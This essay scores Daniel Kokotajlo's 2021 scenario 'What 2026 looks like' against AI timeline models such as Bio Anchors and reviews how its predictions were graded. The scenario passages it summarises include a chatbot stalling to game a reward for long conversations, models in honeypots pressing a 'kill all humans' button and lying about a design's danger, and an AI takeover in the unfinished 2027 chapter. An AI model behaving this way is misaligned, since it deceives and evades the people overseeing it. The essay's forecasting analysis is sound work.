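# Narrative AI scenarios written in 2021, scored against the quantitative timeline models of the same years

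## What was being forecast in 2021, and what would count as being right?

In the early 2020s a small group of researchers tried to forecast when artificial intelligence would change the world economy as deeply as the Industrial Revolution had. Most of the influential forecasts were quantitative models that gave a probability for each possible arrival year by extrapolating the falling cost of computing or the long history of economic growth. The median year was in the 2050s in the best-known model and after 2100 in several others.

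In *What 2026 looks like*, published on 6 August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo instead wrote a history of the years 2022 to 2026 as though they had already happened. He worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. Many readers now remember the piece as uncannily accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a 2025 post by a blogger who had worked with Kokotajlo on his next scenario, says "He got it all right", then immediately lists things he got wrong.

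Whether the story beat the models depends on what each was forecasting, and the overlap is smaller than the comparison suggests.

### Language models in mid-2021

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. In mid-2021 the argument was mostly about GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced a year earlier. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists it as the largest known dense language model (one that uses all its parameters on every word), over a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2.

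Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, found that GPT-3 could often do a task without further training when its prompt included solved examples, typically 10 to 100. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and larger models benefited more from the examples. Even the largest model did poorly on some tests of logical inference and reading comprehension. Most people never used GPT-3, because OpenAI offered it only through a controlled interface for developers. ChatGPT was released almost sixteen months after Kokotajlo published.

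Larger models had so far performed better, and researchers disagreed about how long that would continue. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had reported that performance follows a power law in model size, data and computing power, so each tenfold increase cuts the prediction error by about the same proportion. *The scaling hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) argued that neural networks would keep showing new abilities as they absorbed more data and computing power. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) describes an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3, where one participant said that the growth of capability with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Others thought that language models were bound to exploit shallow correlations in their data. The organisers left open whether scale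 would ever produce causal reasoning and common sense.

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, drafted that July, the pseudonymous nost (2021) accepted that the error would keep falling but doubted that this would make models noticeably smarter at any feasible size. nost thought a real gain might take one more order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of scale, or a hundred more orders of magnitude. BERT-Large, which is 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper once researchers had trained it on each task. nost expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal".

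Two years after GPT-3, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalled "much scoffing" at the paper and described the consensus as "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". Branwen was a party to the dispute, so this recollection deserves some skepticism. The phrase also matches a verdict by nost, who was complaining about how OpenAI had tested the model. Still, anyone who wrote in August 2021 that companies would build ever larger models and sell chatbots made from them was taking a side in that dispute.

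### Compute, algorithms and "transformative"

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. PaLM, a 2022 Google model, took 2.5 × 10²⁴, roughly eight times as much, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

**Algorithmic progress** is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In the 2025 chapter of *What 2026 looks like*, better training methods have cut the compute needed to train a giant model to a tenth of what it was in 2020. The price of compute, which is not part of algorithmic progress, has also fallen tenfold. Together, these changes mean that a training run that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 costs ten million.

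**Effective compute** is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If methods are ten times as efficient as in 2020, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is equivalent to one of 10²⁶ FLOP using 2020 methods.

In the 2020 compute model, **transformative AI** means software that would raise the growth rate of the world economy about tenfold. The world economy grows at 2–3% a year, so the threshold is 20–30%, and at 20% output doubles in under four years. A system could outscore people on every exam and still not meet this threshold. The definition concerns the growth the software would cause if everyone who could profit from it used it, so transformative AI could in principle exist for a while before growth statistics changed.

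### A story and a distribution

Kokotajlo wrote his story for an event he had described two months earlier in *Vignettes workshop* (2021). Participants would write plausible future histories, criticize the implausible parts of each other's, revise them and repeat. He wrote his own one year at a time, starting with 2022 and taking each year as given when he wrote the next.

The result is a long chain of linked claims with no probabilities attached. If a story makes twenty claims and each has an 80% chance of coming true given the ones before it, the chance that all twenty come true is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Even an excellent narrative forecast will therefore almost certainly fail as a whole, so it makes sense to score it only claim by claim. Kokotajlo wrote that he expected the world to diverge quickly from his trajectory, and that he had to "make a bunch of stuff up" to reach the level of detail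 he wanted. Without probabilities, readers can't tell which claims he would have bet on and which were filler.

Unlike a narrative scenario, a timeline model gives a probability for every year and almost no description of what the world looks like on the way. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) presented the model now known as Bio Anchors. It estimates the training compute that transformative AI would need from biological quantities such as the size of the human brain, then calculates when somebody could afford it. As Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI*, the model's training run would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021, so the forecast depends on how fast that cost falls and how fast budgets rise. In her announcement, Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux".

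The two methods were not independent. In a note to his 2025 chapter, Kokotajlo says he basically used Cotra's forecasts for the price of compute and for algorithmic progress, sped up by about 50%, with a little less willingness to spend. Because part of his story rests on a formal model, comparing the two methods is a less clean test of informal judgment against formal modelling than it sounds.

### The main forecasts, 2020 to 2023

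Unless a line cites another source, the medians below come from a January 2023 review by the research group Epoch AI, which compared most of the period's forecasts. Epoch AI interpolated some of its figures by fitting a curve to the few points an author had published.

- May 2020: Branwen's essay on scaling, a claim about a trend with no arrival year attached.
- 2020: David Roodman's growth model of the world economy, which Epoch AI left out for want of an explicit AI forecast.
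- September 2020: Cotra's Bio Anchors, median 2052.
- 2021: Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, built on base rates of success in research; 20% by 2100.
- August 2021: Kokotajlo's scenario, no date in the text; he later gave his median at the time as about 2029.
- 2021: Holden Karnofsky's own judgment, about 50% by 2060.
- 2022: AI Impacts survey of 738 machine-learning researchers, median 2059.
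- 2022: Cotra's revised personal view, median 2040.
- September 2022: Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records; median 2043 after a later revision.
- October 2022: Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, median 2039.
- 2023: Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model, which adds to Bio Anchors the effect of AI automating its own research.

These forecasters were predicting different things. Samotsvety forecast when a system would pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts, which is very different from a tenfold rise in economic growth. Cotra moved her forecast from 2052 to 2040 partly because she lowered the bar for what counts as transformative.

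Epoch AI noticed that judgment-based forecasts tended to give earlier dates than model-based ones. This is limited evidence in favor of judgment, because most of the judgment-based forecasts date from 2022 and Bio Anchors from 2020, so the later forecasters had two more years of evidence. Epoch AI included only forecasts that had a fuller explanation and were easy to summarize as probabilities, and it named Kokotajlo's as one it had left out.

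### Four things to score

Any of these forecasts can be judged by events along the way, input quantities, economic effects or the headline date, meaning the median arrival year.

| What to score | In the 2021 story | In the models | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events along the way | For example, AI matches human experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | Almost none | Settled for 2022–2025; the 2026 chapter has under three months to run |
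| Input quantities | Largest training run about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 | Price of compute, algorithmic progress, spending | Measurable for past years; open for later decades |
| Economic effects | No acceleration of world growth by 2026 | Growth of 20–30% a year from transformative AI | The near-term claim is close to settled; the large one is open |
| Headline date | None in the text; author's median about 2029 | 2052 for Bio Anchors, after 2100 for semi-informative priors | Open |

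A forecast can be hard to score even after its outcome is known. Machines beat people at Diplomacy in late 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten, three years before the date in the story. A scorer has to decide whether to count that forecast as correct about the event or wrong about the year. Algorithmic progress is even harder to score because researchers have to estimate it and can't measure it directly.

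In a later review of his post, Kokotajlo disclosed that his unfinished chapter for 2027 had AI taking over the world, with a "singularity" (runaway technological change) between 2027 and 2029. He suspected that many readers who expected transformative AI more than twenty years out had read the published chapters and found them about right. If so, people whose dates for transformative AI differed by decades found the same five years of events plausible, and we can't tell whose date is right just from those events coming true. Kokotajlo would dispute this, because he argued that the abilities AI has in the story by 2026 are nearly all it needs to speed up its own research, so if the world matches the story, we should expect upheaval soon. One commenter who disagreed put general AI in the mid-2030s and its large effects in the 2050s and 2060s, and late 2026 is too early to settle the argument.

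A model can fail the other way round, with good inputs and a bad date. In simplified form, a compute model puts arrival at

year = 2020 + (R − C) / g

where 10^R is the effective compute that transformative AI requires, 10^C is what the largest projects used in 2020, and g is the number of orders of magnitude added each year. Take C as 23.5, roughly GPT-3, and suppose for illustration that g is 0.5. If R is 34, the date is 2041. If R is 30, it is 2033. A modeller could forecast g perfectly, year after year, and still be eight years out because of R, which nobody can observe until transformative AI arrives. According to Epoch AI, the estimates of required compute in Bio Anchors run from 10²⁴ to 10⁵² FLOP. At half an order of magnitude a year, that range is 56 years wide. PaLM passed the bottom of it in 2022 without transforming anything, which removes only the lowest values.

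*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes, roughly, that much of Cotra's model held up but that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". That may prove correct, but it is a judgment about the future, and it concerns the arrival of general AI. A date near 2050 is easier to defend if the test is a tenfold rise in growth.

The arrival of transformative AI in the next few years would not refute Bio Anchors outright, since Epoch AI reads the model as giving it an 8% chance by 2030. Kokotajlo's median of about 2029 implies roughly 50% by the same year. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, and both forecasts mean the same thing by it, the outcome favours Kokotajlo by about six to one, and someone who had trusted the two equally should move to about 86% for Kokotajlo. If it does not arrive by then, the odds are 92 to 50 in favour of Bio Anchors, and the same person should move to only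 about 65% for the model. An arrival by 2030 would barely help to choose between Bio Anchors and semi-informative priors, which gave 6% by that year, although by 2100 Bio Anchors gives 78% and semi-informative priors 20%.

Karnofsky titled his reply to sceptics *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. A forecast that bounds timelines is hard to prove wrong with a single date, and it earns correspondingly little credit if the date turns out to be accurate. The events and the inputs offer many more observations, most of which are already available.

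## What did the 2021 scenario "What 2026 Looks Like" say?

The published story has five chapters, one for each year from 2022 to 2026. A few of its claims include checkable numbers, such as the size of the largest training run in 2024. Many more are loose descriptions, such as "the hype is insane now", that two fair-minded scorers could mark differently.

### How and why Kokotajlo wrote it

Kokotajlo (2021) announced the vignettes workshop on the website of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The workshop was meant to help participants understand their own views better. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), a collection of such stories, had similar aims, and neither source lists forecasting accuracy among them. One of the project's aims was to check that abstract views about AI have a plausible concrete version, especially views in which humanity goes extinct or a safety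 proposal works.

Kokotajlo wanted to make the story as realistic as he could, and he wrote that he knew of no alternative that was equally detailed and clearly more plausible. He admitted that at many points he had settled for something that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of anything better and needed to move on.

Daniel Kokotajlo posted the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum as *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (kokotajlod, 2021). The subtitle, which he later dropped, is a little misleading, because a story can't have a median the way a date can. In an interview for the magazine Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he described each chapter as his best guess at a plausible continuation of the one before, and said he had never been confident that every detail would happen.

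He gave several reasons for writing a story. Serious discussion of AI's future was very abstract. People argued about GDP acceleration, or about whether one actor or several would end up with the most powerful systems, but rarely described what any of this would look like. Fiction writers usually start from an ending and arrange the events to reach it, whereas he wanted to work forwards, in the order events would happen. Readers had also found alignment researcher Paul Christiano's AI catastrophe stories helpful, although those stories had almost no dates or numbers.

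Kokotajlo also quoted Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, asking for a trajectory that gave world GDP in every year until an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves extremely fast. Shlegeris said he could write a consistent trajectory only if the takeoff was ridiculously fast. The published story doesn't really meet this request, since it contains no GDP figures and stops before any explosion.

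Five years later, Kokotajlo told Collier that stories complement probability forecasts but do not replace them. In his experience, writing out a possibility can make it look more plausible, because each step turns out to make sense, or less plausible, because the author can't fix the plot holes. It can also raise questions that nobody had thought to ask.

In the introduction to *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo also asked anyone who later faulted his judgment because the story diverged from reality to produce their own story from 2021. He said he would respectfully concede if theirs was as detailed as his and more accurate.

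This challenge is a reasonable guard against hindsight, because a critic in 2026 can easily pick out the claims that now look silly. But if we can learn little about his judgment from his misses until somebody produces a rival story, we can learn little from his hits either, because the rival story might have had the same ones. The challenge also excludes critics who made the respectable choice in 2021 to give careful probabilities on a few questions rather than write fiction.

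### 2022: chatbots and "bureaucracies"

In the first chapter, GPT-3 is obsolete. OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have models about the size of GPT-3, trained on images and video as well as text. They also fine-tune these models (train them further) for narrower purposes, such as answering questions correctly or holding a conversation. The resulting chatbots are fun and erratic. Intellectuals consider them shallow, and they aren't much use for anything important, but people pay for them anyway.

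The day after posting, Kokotajlo learned that chatbots were already a business. He added a note that the Chinese market was worth $420 million a year, with 10 million active users, and that an article put the world market at about $2 billion, growing 30% a year. He predicted faster growth. At 30% a year, the world market would reach about $7.4 billion in 2026, so his prediction is fairly easy to check if the scorer can find out what the article counted as a chatbot.

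Kokotajlo uses **bureaucracy** to mean a system built from many calls to a language model, in which each call does one job and passes its output on. In his example, a user tells an assistant, "Buy me a USB stick". The main bureaucracy identifies this as a shopping task and activates a smaller bureaucracy, which searches the web, perhaps compares prices and reviews, and makes the purchase. Another component might build websites. In the 2022 chapter, people are mostly dreaming about such assistants, and the ones they can use aren't very good.

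A bureaucracy lets a language model do more than it can in one forward pass, which is a single run of the network from input to output. Each pass yields only a small piece of the answer, and Kokotajlo compared it to a snap judgment. A model can do something closer to reasoning if it writes notes to itself, so that each pass can build on the ones before it. Researchers now call these notes a chain of thought. A designer can go further and have several copies of the model call one another and review each other's work.

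Kokotajlo told Collier that each of these was the obvious next step after the one before, and that "bureaucracies" are basically what people now call agent frameworks. He couldn't remember whether anybody was working on them in 2021. The 2021 text does include the notes and the division of labour, though hindsight may make the steps seem more obvious than they were.

### 2023: hype and very large bills

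In the scenario, the biggest models have about half a trillion parameters by 2023. Training one takes a year, costs hundreds of millions of dollars and uses a significant fraction of the chips that Nvidia and its competitors make. Companies are finding it hard to build bigger ones.

Half a trillion parameters is only about three times the size of GPT-3, which was itself over a hundred times the size of GPT-2. One commenter asked whether such a small increase would make much difference. Replying to another, Kokotajlo confirmed that he expected parameter growth to slow significantly. The story was therefore a less bold bet on scale than some readers may remember, at least in parameter count.

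"What 2026 Looks Like" is bolder in its commercial forecast, in which revenue is high enough to recoup the cost of training within a year or so. A company could reach that point without being profitable, because it also has to pay its staff and run the model for customers. Venture capitalists invest heavily in startups that build on the models, though most of the startups' products don't work yet. Critics write bitter essays denying that the models have common sense, while enthusiasts say that AI assistants and companions are coming soon.

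In the story, self-driving cars and delivery drones still haven't arrived. Most people think current methods can't handle the complexity of the real world. A minority thinks the methods would work if the models were a hundred times larger, or if they could crash a hundred thousand times during training. Neither option is affordable, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

Kokotajlo's scenario also covers people who worry about AI risk, the group he knew best. Almost half of them come to expect some sort of point of no return by 2030, partly because talking to the new chatbots is uncanny. They start a big project to automate interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

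### 2024: a plateau, a chip war and propaganda

In the scenario's 2024, nobody trains a substantially bigger model. Companies spend their money on fine-tuning and on distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The largest training run so far has used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kokotajlo added that figure, one of the most checkable in the story, and some remarks about GDP after a newsletter writer observed that the post was mostly qualitative. He replied that he had meant it to be more quantitative and had thought parameter counts were enough.

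The figure is about 160 times the compute of GPT-3. The model has only three times as many parameters, so each parameter would get over fifty times as much training compute. Most of the growth in this part of the story therefore comes from training for longer and on more data. The parameter counts are not entirely consistent. Models have half a trillion parameters in 2023 and are not substantially bigger in 2024, but in 2025 they are "trillions of parameters big already". Kokotajlo told Collier that the trillions came from extrapolating the trends in Cotra's work. The same outcome could count as a hit or a miss, depending on which sentence a scorer picks.

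In the scenario, the hype about AI starts to fade. Most people who enjoy chatbots already use them, so the number of users grows more slowly. A stereotype develops of the naive loner whose only friend is a chatbot and who believes it is conscious. Some applications that failed in 2023 now work, but they fall far short of expectations.

In the scenario, the United States and China are in a "full-on chip battle", with export controls and tariffs, but this does little to slow hardware progress overall. The global chip shortage is easing because manufacturers have had time to build many new factories. AI also helps design chips, an effect Kokotajlo called small but growing. Nobody can detect whether AI is accelerating GDP.

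The models still can't act reliably on their own. Engineers try the notes-to-self method, but it works much less well than they had hoped, because the model drifts off task and ends up writing gibberish. Alignment failures are crude and easy to fix. In Kokotajlo's example, a company rewards its chatbot for long conversations, notices that the chatbot is blatantly stalling, and changes the reward. No model deceives anyone cleverly enough to serve as a warning.

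About half of the chapter is about persuasion. Russia and other states use language models to produce online propaganda cheaply. Publishers use a fine-tuned model to write alternative headlines and opening paragraphs, then test them. Some groups go further and train models on polling data, rewarding them when their output moves readers towards a chosen opinion. Political campaigns do this a lot before what the story calls "Harris' election". Social networks adjust their recommendations to make users less likely to post hate speech in the next 48 hours, and chatbots gently steer people towards approved views.

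Kokotajlo wrote that most Americans get their news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. After Katja Grace pointed out that many older Americans use television, radio and newspapers, he added a note saying he had probably exaggerated. Two days after the story was posted on the forum, JP Addison commented on it and singled out the propaganda discussion as an important model. Kokotajlo now thinks his propaganda predictions basically missed, so an informed reader's judgment in 2021 was not a reliable guide to which claims would hold up.

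### 2025: Diplomacy, and models that run for longer

The milestone of 2025 is that AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts. In this board game players negotiate, make alliances and betray each other, so a good player has to combine conversation with planning. The story describes how researchers get there:

1. They take a giant model that has already learned from text, images and video.
2. They make it one component of a bureaucracy whose other parts are also neural networks.
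3. They train the whole system by reinforcement learning, meaning that it plays many games and they reward it for playing well.
4. They have it play large numbers of humans too, so that it doesn't learn tricks that only work against other AIs.

In the story, a million gamers join the website that the researchers built for this purpose. Kokotajlo used Diplomacy mainly as a way to combine the broad knowledge of language models with the goal-directed behaviour of game-playing AI. He told Collier that he picked it because it seemed like a game that a language model could learn. The story therefore contains at least two separate claims: that AI would reach expert level at Diplomacy in 2025, and that training on games would produce useful agents.

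In "What 2026 Looks Like", making models bigger has gone out of fashion. Researchers instead run models for longer before they answer, in bureaucracies of various designs, and look for ways to train those bureaucracies to generalize better and keep learning while in use. This is probably the story's most specific technical forecast, because it describes a change in where companies spend their effort.

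In the scenario, safety researchers ask the models whether they are aligned and whether larger versions would kill everyone. They also set up honeypots, situations where an AI seems to have something to gain from treachery. Some models press a "kill all humans" button and lie about how dangerous a proposed design is. The press gets excited, but few people change their minds, because other researchers can contrive situations where the models refuse to press the button, or explain that Islam is true. Kokotajlo later told Collier that he had included the religious example as a control. If a questioner can get a model to say anything, one alarming answer is weak evidence about what the model would do.

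Models are still poor at research. Most of their ideas about alignment sound plausible but are garbage, although at least one good idea has come from an AI, probably by luck. At least one popular post on LessWrong, the forum where Kokotajlo published the story, turns out to have been written mostly by an AI.

### 2026: assistants that work

The last chapter begins, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." Developers train bigger models for longer on more games, and one result is a companion that plays video games with its user and talks intelligently about them. The same technology finally makes assistants work for serious economic tasks. Everything people in 2021 dreamed of doing with GPT-3 is now happening. Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, mostly for practical help.

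In the scenario, the hype returns and the stock market goes crazy. Demand for chips exceeds supply again, despite a huge number of new factories. World GDP still isn't growing any faster, which Kokotajlo compared to the internet's failure, in his view, to speed up growth. Technology companies do well and some workers lose their jobs to automation, much as in earlier waves of technology. A sceptic about transformative AI could have accepted all of this in 2021.

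In the political half of the chapter, four censorship and propaganda regimes divide the internet: the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Most people stay inside one of them and absorb its opinions without noticing. The right's territory is technically backward because good propaganda models are expensive and the best engineers work elsewhere. Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" version of the internet with its own email, social network and payment system, all of them buggy. Western governments can hardly function, and people call it a miracle that the United States has avoided civil war.

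When a commenter doubted that culture could change as quickly as the scenario described, Kokotajlo partly agreed. He still thought separate right-wing platforms would begin to appear within five years, but said a complete set of them by about 2024 was probably too bold.

### Chatbots that talk about their feelings

The story ends by describing what Kokotajlo called "chatbot class consciousness", after the Marxist idea that workers come to understand their shared position in society. In the story, people ask chatbots what they feel and want millions of times a day. Chatbots that know nothing about themselves give disappointing answers, which training discourages, so they learn to describe what they are and how companies trained them. At first they contradict themselves, which is embarrassing, so training pushes each model towards one consistent account.

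In "What 2026 Looks Like", what chatbots say depends on what users and companies reward. When a chatbot offends some group, the group spreads screenshots, and the company adjusts the training until the chatbot says the right thing. Some companies also try to stop their chatbots from claiming feelings. Users find those chatbots boring and get around the restriction, for example by asking about "anticipation of negative reward" instead of pain. The companies compromise by letting the chatbot talk about its feelings after warning that the matter is speculative. In 2026, the chatbots describe some things as painful and others as pleasurable, complain that the system is unjust, and express hope for a utopia shared by humans and AIs.

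If the argument is right, what a chatbot says about its feelings is very poor evidence about whether it has any, because training would produce the same words either way. Kokotajlo left open whether chatbots have feelings. In the story, if any humans know the answer, they can't convince the others.

The weak assumption is that competition would force companies to give users what they found interesting. By October 2023 Kokotajlo had reversed the prediction, reasoning that a handful of large companies controlled the best models and could resist the pressure together. Later he wondered whether he had been right the first time. He told Collier that he had probably put too much weight on market forces, but he still values the passage because writing the scenario made him think of the question.

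### The missing 2027 chapter

Kokotajlo had meant to continue until the story reached a singularity, extinction or utopia. Soon after ChatGPT came out, he explained in a comment under *What 2026 looks like* that he had stopped because he found the AI takeover in his unfinished draft of 2027 difficult and confusing to write about, and wanted to get the earlier chapters online first. He wrote little in the draft about AI accelerating its own progress, but he thought this would probably lead to a singularity in about 2028 or 2029, with Dyson swarms (vast clouds of solar collectors around the sun). He described the story as flesh on a skeleton of trends, and said that the same trends predicted the takeover.

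In the same comment he said his median in 2021 had been "something like 2029". He volunteered a date that events could soon prove wrong, which counts in his favour. But he was recalling it more than a year later, after joining OpenAI and after his timelines had shortened somewhat (mostly, he said, because of public information), so it deserves less weight than a date published at the time. The closest thing in the original text is a remark that almost half of the AI risk community would expect a point of no return by 2030, which is a forecast of other people's opinions.

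Kokotajlo didn't define what the 2029 median was a median for, so it may refer to the singularity and fit the draft exactly. If it refers to the takeover, the story ran about two years ahead of his own median. Stories built from best guesses tend to run early. Suppose the path to some event has four steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. A writer who always chooses the likelier option gets there in four years, but the chance of it happening that fast is only 13%, and the median is eight years. Similarly, Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge in a note to their 2025 scenario that the story shows roughly their most likely outcome and that their median date for general AI is somewhat later.

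## How much of the scenario came true?

A little over half of the claims for 2022 to 2024 came true as Kokotajlo wrote them, and a fifth were plainly wrong, according to a claim-by-claim grading from February 2025. The predictions for 2025 and 2026 have been somewhat less accurate so far. Most of the political ones were wrong, and so was the prediction that language models would become useful agents by playing games.

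### Spicer's grading of 2022 to 2024

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Jonny Spicer (2025) listed everything in the first three chapters that he could reasonably call a meaningful prediction. He didn't quantify the vague ones. "The hype is building" became "In 2022, the hype is building", and he gave it the same weight as the prediction about the size of the largest training run.

He gave each claim two scores, on scales that a group called Arb Research had used in an earlier study of science-fiction writers. For correctness, a claim got 2 if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. Difficulty ran from 1 to 5:

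- 1: already generally known
- 2: expert consensus
- 3: speculative but on trend
- 4: above trend, or oddly detailed
- 5: prescient, with no trend to go on

Multiplying the two scores gives a "smartness" score between 0 and 10. A correct statement of what everybody already knew earns 2 points, and a correct prediction that wasn't based on any trend earns 10. A wrong claim earns 0 regardless of difficulty, so a forecaster is penalized no more for getting an easy claim wrong than for getting a hard one wrong.

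| Chapter | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Claims | Mean correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The yearly counts are Spicer's, and the bottom row and the means are calculated from them. His own totals were 19 right, 8 partly right and 6 wrong, which add up to 33, but he printed 35. A commenter noticed the mistake but incorrectly gave the total as 37. Elsewhere in the post Spicer says he recorded 33 predictions, so he may have added two later and forgotten to update the row.

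Spicer also reported an average correctness of 1.43, which is higher than his own data give. The 35 claims in his yearly rows earn 47 points, an average of 1.34, and his totals give an average of 1.39. He changed several scores after showing a first version to Eli Lifland, the forecaster who later worked with Kokotajlo on the 2025 scenario, so the table and the reported average may come from different versions of his spreadsheet. The error makes Kokotajlo's predictions look slightly more accurate but doesn't change the overall result.

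Accuracy fell from 78% fully right in 2022 to 50% in 2023 and 44% in 2024. Spicer thought a decline was unsurprising, particularly because Kokotajlo was trying to get the general direction right rather than make concrete predictions. The subject also changed. About half of the 2024 chapter is about propaganda and censorship, which hardly come up in the previous two chapters, so we can't attribute the whole decline to distance in time.

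Spicer was most impressed by the claims that revenue would cover training costs within a year or so (2023), that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024, and that the largest training run by then would take about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Every claim he marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so in his judgment Kokotajlo got nothing wrong that experts agreed on in 2021.

Spicer thought two claims about 2024 were the least accurate. One was that the hype would fade and chatbot growth would slow because most people who wanted a chatbot already had one. The other was that the chip shortage would ease because manufacturers had built "lots of new fabs" (chip factories). Using Wikipedia, Spicer counted seven new factories between 2022 and 2024. Three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

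Spicer did all of this scoring in about an hour, or less than two minutes per claim. He says he mostly followed his intuition and did a quick web search when he was particularly unsure. Lifland didn't check every claim carefully and doesn't endorse every score. The share of claims scored as right would range from 54% if all nine ambiguous claims were marked wrong to 80% if they were all marked right.

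The comments under the post give some idea of how much another grader's scores might differ. One reader called the claim about fading hype "completely on the money", though Spicer considered it one of the worst misses. Another pointed out that Spicer had supported the compute figure with DeepSeek's V3, which took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the forecast. The reader suggested Grok-2, at 3 × 10²⁵, and Spicer changed the source. Grok-2 is a better match, but the claim is about the largest training run of the period, and one model near the forecast doesn't establish how large that run was.

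### The comparison with Asimov

Spicer compared Kokotajlo's averages, 1.43 for correctness and 3.37 for smartness, with Arb's figures for Isaac Asimov, 0.82 and 2.50. He called the comparison "somewhat unfair" because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average. The Kokotajlo claims that Spicer graded were about events at most three and a half years ahead.

The accuracy of a prediction depends heavily on how far ahead it is made. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* cites two studies of predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. His predictions for 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong, while 52% of those for 2019 were flatly false.

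The two records also come from different kinds of text and different graders. Karnofsky had commissioned Arb to find out how well non-specialists who enjoy thinking about the future predict it. Arb searched 475 files of nonfiction by Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and contractors scored the hundreds of predictions it found. Kokotajlo's claims, by contrast, all come from a story. Asimov's average also depends on which predictions are counted. Karnofsky included only those for 30 or more years ahead that Arb could resolve, and found 23 correct, 29 incorrect and 14 ambiguous, for an average of 0.91 rather than 0.82.

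Dividing a forecaster's smartness score by their correctness score gives the average difficulty of the claims that earned points. Fully right claims count twice as much as partly right ones in this average. It is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo (2.5 with the corrected average), between "expert consensus" and "speculative but on trend", and about 3.0 for Asimov. Kokotajlo therefore has the higher smartness score because he was right more often, even though the graders rated the claims that earned him points as easier on average. Graders who already know the outcome may well underrate how hard a claim was in 2021.

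### A language model as grader

Spicer also tested whether OpenAI's o3-mini could find the scenario's predictions. He gave it the text in short chunks, asked it to list every prediction, then asked again for any it had missed. It returned 29, and he judged 23 of them valid. He had recorded 33 himself.

The model found two claims that Spicer had overlooked. One was Kokotajlo's added note that the chatbot market would grow faster than 30% a year, which Spicer had misread although it contains the word "predict". The other was a remark in the 2024 chapter that the first big use of AI persuasion had been to reduce vaccine hesitancy in 2022.

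The model also made mistakes that would be hard to catch without rereading the original. It merged separate claims and skipped whole passages, including the one about models that go off task and produce gibberish. It turned a sentence about China's plans for Taiwan in 2024 into a prediction for 2030.

Spicer had o3-mini grade only the claims for 2022 and 2023, because its knowledge ended in October 2023 and he gave it no web search. Its correctness scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a 0-to-2 scale, and its difficulty scores by 0.83. If 0.75 is the average absolute difference over his 19 claims for those years, marking every claim "right" would have matched his scores more closely, with a difference of 0.47, and marking every claim "ambiguous" would have done about as well as the model, at 0.74. Spicer called the results "mediocre" and expected web search to help a lot.

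Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes another trial, in which language models found and scored predictions in a single newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of the predictions one model found matched Arb's, and seven of those ten got the same score. Across different runs, GPT-4o, an older model, found between 6 and 17 predictions in the article, while o1 was more consistent and found between 12 and 17. Human readers also have difficulty deciding what counts as one prediction, and every percentage in this kind of grading depends on that decision.

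### Scott Alexander's verdict

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, wrote "He got it all right" but listed three exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as the scenario predicted. AI beat people at Diplomacy in late 2022, not in 2025, and the predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda "failed to materialize". Alexander made no judgment about the period from mid-2025 onwards. He thought someone who didn't know the publication date could take the piece for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

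His exceptions don't include either of the claims that Spicer considered furthest off. He also made 2021 sound more distant than it was. The scenario came out about sixteen months before ChatGPT, not two years. He wrote that only researchers and a few hobbyists had ever talked to an AI, but Kokotajlo himself, in a note, put the number of active chatbot users in China at 10 million, though those chatbots were much cruder than ChatGPT.

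Whether the scenario got the chip controls right depends on how it is read. Alexander counted them as a timing error. Collier, in her interview with Kokotajlo, gave him credit for foreseeing them, although he had put them two years late. Read literally, the sentence about a "full-on chip battle" describes 2024 correctly and doesn't specify when the controls began. But the chapters for 2022 and 2023 don't mention them, so a reader who relied on the story for dates would have been surprised in late 2022.

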